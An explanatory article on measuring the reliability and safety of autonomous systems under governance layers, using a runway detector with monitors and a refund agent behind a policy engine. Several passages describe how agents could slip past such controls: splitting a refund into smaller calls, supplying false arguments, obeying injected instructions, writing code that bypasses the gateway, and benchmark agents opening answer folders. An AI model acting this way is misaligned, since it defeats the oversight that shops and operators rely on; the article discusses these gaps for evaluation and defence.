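# Evaluating the reliability and safety of autonomous systems that run under a governance layer

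## What a governed autonomous system is and which qualities it is judged on

An autonomous system makes decisions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal without full, direct human control. *Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) takes this definition from earlier work. The definition covers driverless cars and inspection drones as well as software that answers customers and pays out money. Automation is simpler because an automated process follows a fixed sequence of steps, while an autonomous system chooses its steps as it goes.

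Many autonomous systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It might be a neural network that finds objects in camera images, or a language-model agent, which is a large language model with access to tools such as databases and payment systems. Engineers cannot list in advance everything such a part will do, so they often put a governance layer around it. This is software outside the learned component that monitors its proposed outputs or actions and can allow, block, change or escalate them. When the layer intervenes, the system switches to a fallback, which is a safe action or a simpler controller. The learned component, the governance layer and the fallback make up the governed system, which passengers or customers depend on as a whole.

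*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 30 specialists, describes assurance, the work of establishing that a system deserves trust, as an open problem for autonomous systems. It notes that much current practice copies methods used for conventional computer-controlled machinery.

### A runway detector and its monitors

A vision-based landing aid calculates an aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built an experimental version of the first stage, a neural network that draws a box around the runway, and arranged three monitors in series with it.

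The monitors depend on an operational domain, the conditions under which designers intend the system to work. Dario and colleagues set four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway from the camera, and it is daytime with clear weather. To be inside the cone, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (roughly 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from the runway, on a descent of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw.

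For example, an aircraft two nautical miles out on a three-degree descent captures an image. The first monitor does not use the image. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite-navigation and inertial sensors would supply, with the cone, and they fit. The second monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges, and rejects any image with a value at the far extremes of what the training images contained. If low sun had washed out the image, this monitor would have rejected it before the detector ran. This image passes, and the detector proposes a box. The third monitor then checks whether values from the last layer of the network before its output fall within ranges that the researchers recorded from correct detections in training. If they do, the system passes the box to the position calculation.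 Otherwise, it discards the box.

Dario and colleagues do not specify a fallback after a rejection. A real aircraft could switch to another navigation aid or abandon the approach, and which is safer depends on how close it is to the ground. Their first monitor also checks only the cone, because the image collection does not record the weather. It would therefore miss fog, which is outside the operational domain, and detection would depend on the second monitor flagging the image as unusual.

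The arrangement roughly follows guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which separates monitoring of a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues for monitoring the internal representation because an image can look valid and produce a confident output even though the internal features the network normally relies on never became active. According to the paper, established methods exist for monitoring inputs and outputs, but a monitor for the representation itself is still missing.

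### A refund agent and its policy engine

The second example is a customer-service agent for an online shop. A language model reads the customer's message, looks up orders and can call a tool that pays refunds. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, made one commercial governance layer for such agents generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

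AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a design that puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway sends each tool call to a policy engine. A policy is a rule that a machine can evaluate and the governance layer enforces. AWS writes its policies in Cedar, its own open-source language. The engine denies any call that no policy matches, and a policy that forbids a call overrides any that permits it. In one example, the first policy permits refunds below $500 and the second forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

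Suppose a customer reports that a $750 purchase arrived broken. The agent finds the order and proposes a call to the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the reason "Defective product", much like a call that AWS uses to test a refund policy. The gateway intercepts the call. No policy permits a refund of that size, so the engine denies the call and the refund tool never runs. As a fallback, the shop might pass the case to a member of staff. A $300 refund on a recent order would go through. A $300 refund on a four-month-old order would match both policies, and the prohibition would override the permission.

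The check is only as reliable as the facts it receives. AWS points out that some facts, such as a customer's membership tier, can come from a login token that the language model cannot alter, whereas the arguments of a tool call come from the model. In the worked example, the order date is one of those arguments, so an agent that filled in a wrong date could get an old order past the 90-day rule unless the refund tool looked the date up again.

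An agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it takes in one run of the task, such as reading the message, querying the order database, proposing the refund and writing a reply. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, stress that the same agent can take different paths on different runs of the same task, and that a violation may lie in the sequence even when each step looks harmless. The refund rules have this gap. If an agent split a $900 refund into two calls of $450, each call would satisfy both policies, because Cedar evaluates each request separately. Some designers therefore write policies that refer to the path so far as well as to the next action.

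### Outside the component, inside it, and above it

The shop could also forbid refunds above $500 in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Kaptein and colleagues accept that such an instruction makes violations rarer, but nothing stops the refund if the model proposes it anyway. A customer can plant instructions in a support ticket, an attack known as prompt injection, and the model may follow them because language models do not reliably separate commands from data. Self-checks within the agent's own program may not stop the refund either, since an agent that can write code may write code that bypasses them.

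Kaptein and colleagues describe the difference as one between voluntary and enforced compliance. Compliance is voluntary when the agent can skip the call to the policy engine, and enforced when no action can run without passing through it. They argue that only enforced compliance gives guarantees that anyone can verify. Whether a layer counts as outside the system does not depend on what data it can access. The third runway monitor reads the detector's internal values, but it counts as outside the detector because the detector cannot alter or skip it.

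A deployment can also lose external control of its agent. AWS's engine has a log-only mode, useful for testing, that records decisions but blocks nothing, so an agent running in that mode has an observer but no governance layer. AWS also promises interception only for actions that go through the gateway. An agent with permission to execute code might bypass the governed email tool by writing a small function that sends email directly. Kaptein and colleagues treat complete interception as an assumption about the architecture, which nobody has proved for agents that can modify themselves.

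"Governance" can also refer to organisational measures such as review boards, documentation duties and lines of responsibility. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, consider these necessary but observe that they do not determine how a running system should react when a new kind of failure appears. Their example is a hospital assistant that drafts a reply to a patient who asks whether to keep taking a drug after a possible side effect. A separate evaluator scores the draft for safety, and the governance layer adds an estimate of how well reviewers have covered this kind of advice. Because coverage is thin, the layer holds the message and sends the case for verification. A hospital committee may have chosen the threshold, but software applies it to the message while the system is running. Human approval can be part of either kind of governance. Kaptein and colleagues treat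 it as a step that the layer calls for when a policy requires it, and warn that a reviewer who has little time and a lot of context to read may approve requests without properly checking them.

### Reliability, safety and availability

Engineers judge systems like these on quality attributes, the properties that matter beyond basic function. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Much later work draws on these definitions.

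A system can easily have one of these three qualities without the others. A landing aid that rejects every image will never report a false position, and a policy engine with no permitting policies will never allow a bad refund. Both are safe in a narrow sense but useless. Kaptein and colleagues note that the same is true of agents in general, since an engine that blocks every task reduces both the expected violations and the value of the work to zero. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the same point about space flight, where an agency that put safety first without limit would never launch anything.

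A reliable system can also be unsafe. A landing aid that gave the right position on 99,999 approaches and a badly wrong one, close to the ground, on the next would have an excellent reliability figure and might have killed everyone on board. Accidents can also happen without any component failing. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who co-wrote the space-flight argument, discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, whose open car deck let floodwater run to one side as the ship turned. It capsized, and 193 people died. The people responsible for vessel design, cargo, scheduling and operation had each acted "reliably" on the information they had, without seeing how their decisions combined. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, which is a property of the system and not of its components. She told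 MIT News in 2012 that accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that satisfy their requirements. The split refund is a small example, since the payment tool and the policy engine both meet their specifications and the shop still pays out $900.

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, added safety as a characteristic separate from reliability. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces that edition unchanged. The 2023 edition has nine characteristics, which the refund system can illustrate.

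| Characteristic | What it covers | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Functions that meet users' needs | The right customer gets the right amount |
| Performance efficiency | Time, throughput and use of resources | The policy check adds little delay |
| Compatibility | Working alongside other products and exchanging data with them | Agent, gateway and payment tool read the same call format |
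| Interaction capability | Exchange of information with users | The customer learns that the refund needs a staff decision |
| Reliability | Specified functions, for a specified period, without interruption or failure | Valid refunds go through all month |
| Security | Protection of data and defence against attack | A planted instruction exposes no other customer's account |
| Maintainability | Ease of modification | Staff can change the $500 limit without touching the agent |
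| Flexibility | Adaptation to new requirements and settings | The shop can add a new kind of refund |
| Safety | Avoiding states that endanger life, health, property or the environment | Faulty payments do not drain the shop's funds |

The standard divides safety into five parts, two of which almost describe a governance layer with its fallback. "Operational constraint" means keeping operation within safe parameters when a hazard arises. "Fail safe" means entering a safe mode or condition after a failure, though according to a note, it is often very difficult to tell which behaviour is safer in complex systems. Another note explains that the standard treats safety as a capability of the product, while other safety standards define it as freedom from unacceptable risk.

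Availability, by contrast, is part of reliability in ISO/IEC 25010, and evaluators can measure it as the share of time the product is up. That measure can mislead for a governed system, because a gateway that denies every request may still be up all year. Evaluators have to count the useful work the gateway blocked as well as the hours it was down.

The 2023 model does not fit learned components perfectly. A companion standard for AI systems, summarised in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, adds six sub-characteristics and changes the definition of functional correctness, because machine learning systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances.

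### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues also defined three words that people often use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. Many errors never reach the outside of the system, and a fault can lie dormant for years.

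In the landing aid, the fault might be too few training images of worn runway markings. It stays dormant until the aircraft approaches such a runway and the detector draws its box in the wrong place. The detector itself has then failed, but for the governed system as a whole the misplaced box is still only an error. A governance layer is a form of fault tolerance because it may catch such an error, as the third monitor may here, before the flight deck shows a wrong position.

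Rejecting a wrong position leaves the system with no position unless the fallback can supply one by other means. Avižienis and colleagues count the absence of any service as incorrect service, so a rejection without a replacement still counts against reliability, though it is usually safer than using the wrong position.

How often any of this happens depends on the operational profile, which is how frequently each kind of situation in the operational domain occurs in use. For example, a detector that errs on 1% of distant images and 0.1% of close ones errs on 0.19% of all images if a tenth are distant, and on 0.55% if half are. The error rate nearly triples even though the detector and its operational domain stay the same. A reliability figure without a profile therefore does little to predict how often a system will fail at a particular airline or shop.

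### What makes an evaluation formal

For governed systems, an evaluation is formal when it states a property and a model or sampling rule, and its conclusion follows from them. Mathematical proof is one way to do this. AWS's tool Cedar Analysis translates policies into logical formulas and can prove, for example, that a refund policy will never allow any request. The policy's author required customers to hold both gold and platinum status but meant to require either one. The property is that some request could be allowed, the model is the meaning of the Cedar language, and the negative answer covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test.

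Such a conclusion depends on its premises being accurate. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but its example policy tests whether the amount is less than 500. A proof about that policy would be valid, yet the policy would still refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. Models of the physical world leave wider gaps. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for grasping space debris whose engineers formalised 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and limiting the force of the grip, and verified them using both static analysis and runtime monitors. The monitors detected faults that the engineers injected. Trials on a physical testbed also showed that hardware limits interfered with requirements that had appeared to be met in simulation.

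An evaluator can also draw situations at random from the operational profile, count the failures, and state an upper limit on the failure probability at a given confidence level. This limit follows from the sampling rule by a known statistical argument. Developers who need to defend a whole system usually combine several such results in an assurance case, a structured argument for a stated claim.

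A benchmark score lacks that last link. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. They counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. Of the boxes the detector drew, 87% were correct, and it found 78% of the runways. The property is precise, and anyone with the images can repeat the measurement. But some of the images lie outside the operational domain, and no rule connects the collection to the approaches that aircraft fly, so the two percentages measure only the detector's performance on these images. They could support a formal conclusion about landings if the images had been sampled at random from an airline's operational profile.

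## Metrics for the reliability and safety of the whole system

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) requires any reliability claim to include a failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence, because a reliability figure is hard to use without them. The operating envelope describes the conditions the system works in, covering both the operational domain and the operational profile. It specifies the intended users, the mix of inputs, the tools the system relies on and the attacks to expect.

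The definition of failure alone can change the failure rate several-fold. Suppose the refund system receives 1,000 requests, handles 960 correctly, passes 30 to staff and pays out wrongly on 10. Its failure rate is 1% if handovers count as successes and 4% if they count as failures. Pan and colleagues count a handover as a success when the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and asks for human review. A customer who waits two days for an answer might consider that a failure, so publishing both rates is safer. Pan and colleagues also count some correct results as failures, for example when an agent took an unauthorised action along the way or reached the right answer from invented premises. By that definition, some of the 960 might be failures too.

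Evidence also goes out of date, because it applies only to the exact configuration that engineers tested. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes. For example, a shop that raised its refund limit from $500 to $750 could no longer rely on last month's figure for wrong payments.

### Failures per demand, per hour and per mile

A demand is one occasion on which a system must act correctly, such as a refund request or a runway approach. For a system that acts when called on, the basic measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on a demand chosen at random from its operational profile. If each kind of demand makes up a share *w* of use and the system fails on it with probability *p*, the overall probability is the sum of all the *w* × *p*. The runway detector's hypothetical error rates of 0.19%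 and 0.55% came from this sum under two different profiles, and they describe the detector alone. The governed landing aid has its own probability of failure, which depends on how many wrong boxes the monitors catch and whether the fallback can supply a position.

Driving does not divide neatly into demands, so engineers count a car's failures per hour or per mile. At a constant failure rate *λ*, the chance of running for a time *t* without a failure is e^(−*λt*). A system that fails once in 10,000 hours on average has about a 90% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure. Aviation's target is far stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Engineers can convert between a failure rate and a probability of failure on demand if they know the number of demands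 per hour or day. A refund system with 200 requests a day and a 0.1% probability of failure on demand fails about once every five days.

Calculating a rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven, hours worked or tool calls made. Pan and colleagues do not calculate rates from incident reports that lack one. Their worked example uses 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported from tests on Californian public roads between December 2017 and November 2019, together with the mileage. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, not a crash, and may even be the fallback working as intended. Disengagements per mile and crashes per mile can therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same car.

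Failures also tend to cluster. In the simplest model, failures arrive independently and the variance of the monthly counts equals the expected count. Pan and colleagues found about twice that variance for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, while Cruise and Zoox were close to the model. They multiplied the standard errors by the square root of these ratios, about 1.4 for Waymo and 1.7 for Pony AI. Without that correction, an apparent improvement over the months could look more certain than it was.

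Availability is usually calculated as the average time a system runs between outages, divided by the sum of that time and the average repair time. A policy gateway that runs for 999 hours and then takes one hour to restore is available 99.9% of the time. An hour's outage during a sale affects many more customers than an hour's outage at night, so the share of requests that arrive while the gateway is running can be more useful. Neither measure includes the useful work lost when a running governance layer intervenes.

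Safety metrics also need to reflect how bad a failure is. The usual formula for risk multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity. An agent that loses $50 on 1% of runs and one that loses $5,000 on 0.01% of runs both carry a risk of 50 cents a run. The shop could budget for the $50 losses, but 500 test runs would have about a 95% chance of missing the $5,000 one. Pan and colleagues warn that it is common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. An average from a modest test can therefore leave out most of the risk, and rarer failures take many more runs to detect.

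### From a single step to a whole run

An agent may take hundreds of steps in one run, and a small chance of violation at each step adds up. If every step has the same chance *p* of violating a policy and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing a violation. To bring that below 1%, the chance per step would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

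Steps are rarely independent, because an agent builds on what it did earlier. If it misreads an order date, it may go wrong every time it uses that date. If 1 in 10,000 steps is a violation on average, a 1,000-step run will average 0.1 violations, however they are distributed. If violations come in bursts of ten, only about 1% of runs contain any. The share of runs affected can range from 0.01%, if every step of an affected run is a violation, to 10%, if no run contains more than one. Assuming independence gives 9.5%, which is close to the worst case, although clustering puts more violations in each affected run.

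That reassurance holds only if 1 in 10,000 is the true average over complete runs. Engineers may have measured it on isolated steps or short tasks, and long runs can be harder. If the chance of a violation stayed at 1 in 10,000 for the first 500 steps and rose to 1 in 1,000 for the rest, about 42% of runs would contain a violation. To account for such changes, engineers can multiply the chance that the first step is clean by the chance that the second is clean given a clean first step, and so on. Estimating all of these conditional chances requires records of complete runs, and with those records it is usually simpler to count the runs that contain a violation. That count also includes violations that no single step contains, such as the split refund.

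Dependence has the opposite effect when two safeguards must both fail before harm occurs. If a detector gives a wrong position on 1% of images and a monitor misses 1% of wrong positions, multiplying the two gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 images. But fog causes detector errors and may also make the monitor miss far more than 1% of them, so the actual rate could be much higher. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence that the components fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

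### Passing once and passing every time

Agent benchmarks usually measure the share of tasks an agent completes in one attempt. Two other measures, pass@*k* and pass^*k*, use *k* attempts at each task. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. It suits work such as mathematics, where someone can check the attempts and keep a good one. Pass^*k* is the share on which every attempt succeeds, which matters more to a shop that must treat every customer correctly.

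An agent's success rate can be much lower when it must complete a task repeatedly rather than once. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which agents that completed 60% of tasks on one attempt could complete as few as 25% consistently across repeated trials.

Two agents with the same average pass rate can differ in how consistently they pass each task. An erratic agent might have a 90% chance of passing any task, with each attempt independent, while a steady agent always passes the same 90% of tasks and never passes the other 10%.

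| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row | 43% | 90% |

The steady agent is easier to govern because once engineers know which tasks it fails, they can write a policy that sends those tasks to staff. The remaining work then needs little checking. Engineers can't write such a policy for the erratic agent, since it might fail any task. However, the steady agent is worse for customers whose requests fall in the tenth of tasks it fails, because trying again never helps.

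### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing assess reliability and turned the recurring concerns into twelve metrics for agents. They accept that language-model agents do not yet meet the conditions for a classical reliability figure because they lack an agreed definition of failure, a fixed operational profile and stated operating conditions. The twelve metrics are working measures of behaviour that other engineers can compute now. They treat safety as one part of reliability, whereas standards such as ISO/IEC 25010 list the two separately.

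Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between runs, as a share of the longer path |
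| Consistency | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative spread in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
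| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

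Outcome consistency is 1 when a task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, explains that an earlier formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, a mistake spotted by four readers. The corrected formula describes only the runs that took place. With five runs per task, it overstates long-run consistency on average, because a short series often agrees by chance. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, and the erratic agent would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

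One path metric compares which actions an agent takes on different runs, and the other compares their order. Suppose that on one run the refund agent looks up the order, pays and emails the customer, and on another it looks up the order, emails and then pays. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. An auditor would care about the order if the email promised a refund that the policy engine then blocked. Rabanser and colleagues allow users to leave out the path metrics where variety is welcome, as in creative work.

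An agent can also be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. If it states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. The Brier score reflects both properties, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone to measure predictability, subtracting it from 1 so that higher is better. The resulting score needs a baseline for comparison, because an agent that always stated 50% confidence would get 0.75.

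The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a compliance of 0.936, which means the model violated a constraint on 6.4% of tasks. Its harm score of 0.4 means those violations had an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

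The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. They instead treat any fall in safety as a breach of a separate hard limit.

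Keeping the safety score separate solves only part of the problem, because that score is also an average. The highest severity weight is only four times the lowest, so deleting a company's database counts the same as four minor errors on different tasks. An evaluator who wants to limit catastrophes has to count high-severity violations separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do in their breakdown for τ-bench.

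### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks made agents look more predictable, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

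Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also renamed data fields, changed date formats and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then judged from the run records whether the agent had broken constraints, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity or refund the correct amount.

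Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Two more dashboard pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, let readers compare three models of different ages.

| τ-bench, airline | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
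|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed four out of five tasks and still has an overall reliability of 0.70. The metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy, so a model that fails the same tasks every time gets a high consistency score, and robustness depends only on how much accuracy drops under disturbance. By the classical definition of reliability, continuity of correct service, its score on these tasks would be close to 20%, so the overall score is useful only alongside accuracy. The headline finding is that reliability lags behind accuracy, but a model that improves from failing nearly everything to passing half its tasks will often become less consistent,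 so some of that lag comes from how reliability is scored.

**Consistency.** Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, and their use of computing resources was erratic, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. An agent can also score high on consistency by failing repeatedly. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, shares the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, with three agents that answered more than two-thirds of the questions correctly.

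**Robustness.** Most models scored close to 1 for injected faults and changed data formats. The fault test was fairly mild, because the test program in the published pseudocode retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail about a tenth of the time, so an agent would encounter a fault on only about 2% of its calls. Models differed more when tasks were paraphrased. Most of the leading models coped well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that slightly misreading a GAIA question can send an agent into a completely different web search, whereas an airline task on τ-bench leaves fewer ways to go wrong.

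**Predictability.** Newer models were better calibrated, with Anthropic's Claude models generally the best. Discrimination improved modestly on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.69, lower than the 0.75 it would have earned by always stating 50% confidence. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84, the same as an equally accurate agent would have earned by always stating 79.5% confidence. A governance layer that escalated cases whenever GPT-5.5 reported low confidence would therefore have only a weak signal.

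**Safety.** The newest models violated constraints much less often than the oldest. Claude 3 Haiku violated at least one on 64% of tasks, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. On 26 tasks, the two GPT models differ by only one or two runs. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. A $500 limit would stop only some of these, because it would still allow a $300 refund on a $200 order. To catch that refund, a policy would have to compare it with the shop's record of the order.

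The study covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, for each. The scaffold can affect the scores considerably. While checking the GAIA scaffold, Princeton University found that agents failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because of a missing software import. Agents could also open a folder containing the answers, and many had gone straight to websites that hosted the answers. The group fixed these problems before producing the final results. The safety scores are also limited by their reliance on a language model, GPT-4o, as judge. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, those errors would account for about three-quarters of the violations it recorded for GPT-5.5.

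In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, none released after May. The final version had added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the earlier set. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. The dashboard has no data on whether reliability still lags behind accuracy in models released since May.

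The τ-bench set-up that Rabanser and colleagues describe has no policy engine between the model and the airline's database, so these scores are for a learned component and its scaffold. Engineers could score a governed system by repeating the runs with the governance layer and fallback in place, but they would have to change the success test, because τ-bench passes a run only if the database ends in the expected state. If the layer stopped a wrong refund and sent the case to staff, the run would fail just as it would if the airline had paid the refund.

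## Metrics for what the governance layer adds and costs

A governance layer's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. Suppose a runway detector produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a monitor stops 40 of the wrong ones along with 95 correct ones. The monitor has classified 895 outputs correctly, so its accuracy is 89.5%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 95% but stop none of the wrong outputs. Evaluators therefore have to compare the governed system with the same system running without the layer, and measure the difference in both harm and useful work.

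### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures for this comparison, starting from two scores. Both scores cover what happens after the learned component gives an output and the monitor accepts or rejects it. The safety return adds up how safe the system's situation is at each moment until the episode ends, so a collision lowers it sharply. The mission return adds up progress on the task over the same period, so it falls when a car stops or a landing aid supplies no position.

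Each measure is the average difference between two returns over the operational domain, with common situations counting for more than rare ones:

- **Safety gain** is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety return a perfect component would earn minus the safety return with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

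Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the gap in return between a perfect component and the unmonitored one, because the monitored system's return cancels out. This gap is the hazard of the component on its own, so every monitor for the same component in the same domain must have the same total.

In the simplest scoring, the safety return is 0 if a wrong output gets through and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 if the monitor stops a correct output and 1 otherwise. The runway monitor then has a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.010 and an availability cost of 0.095. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.050, the detector's own error rate.

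The monitor catches 80% of errors and stops 10% of correct outputs, but only 40 of its 135 alarms, or 30%, are justified, because a tenth of the correct outputs outnumber all the errors. The monitor is still far better than chance. Stopping 135 outputs at random would catch about seven errors instead of 40, for a safety gain of 0.007 and an availability cost of 0.128.

The simple scoring gives no penalty for stopping a wrong output, even though this leaves the flight deck without a position. Residual hazard also excludes dangers that even a perfect detector would not remove, such as a faulty altimeter.

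### Weighting errors by severity

Now suppose that 45 of the 50 wrong boxes are slightly misplaced, with a severity of 0.1, and five are on a taxiway, with a severity of 1. The detector's own hazard is then (45 × 0.1 + 5 × 1) ÷ 1,000, or 0.0095, and a monitor's value now depends on which errors it stops.

| Errors stopped | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|
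| 40 slight, no severe | 0.0040 | 0.0055 | 42% |
| 35 slight, 5 severe | 0.0085 | 0.0010 | 89% |
| 5 slight, 5 severe | 0.0055 | 0.0040 | 58% |

A monitor that stops ten errors can have a larger safety gain than one that stops 40. The intervention itself may also be dangerous. If every rejection made the pilot abandon the approach close to the ground, and each abandoned approach had a severity of 0.1, the 135 rejections would add 0.0135 of hazard. Even the monitor that stops all five severe errors and 35 slight ones would then have a safety gain of −0.005, so the aircraft would be safer without it. That monitor improves safety only if a rejection has a severity below about 0.063.

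In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) compared monitors for a car detector on about 2,300 road images. When they counted every missed car, monitors based on a decision tree and on naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, had safety gains of 0.193 and 0.185. A monitor that raised alarms at random did slightly better, at 0.202. When they counted only misses that could lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead, naive Bayes did better than the random monitor and the decision tree did worse.

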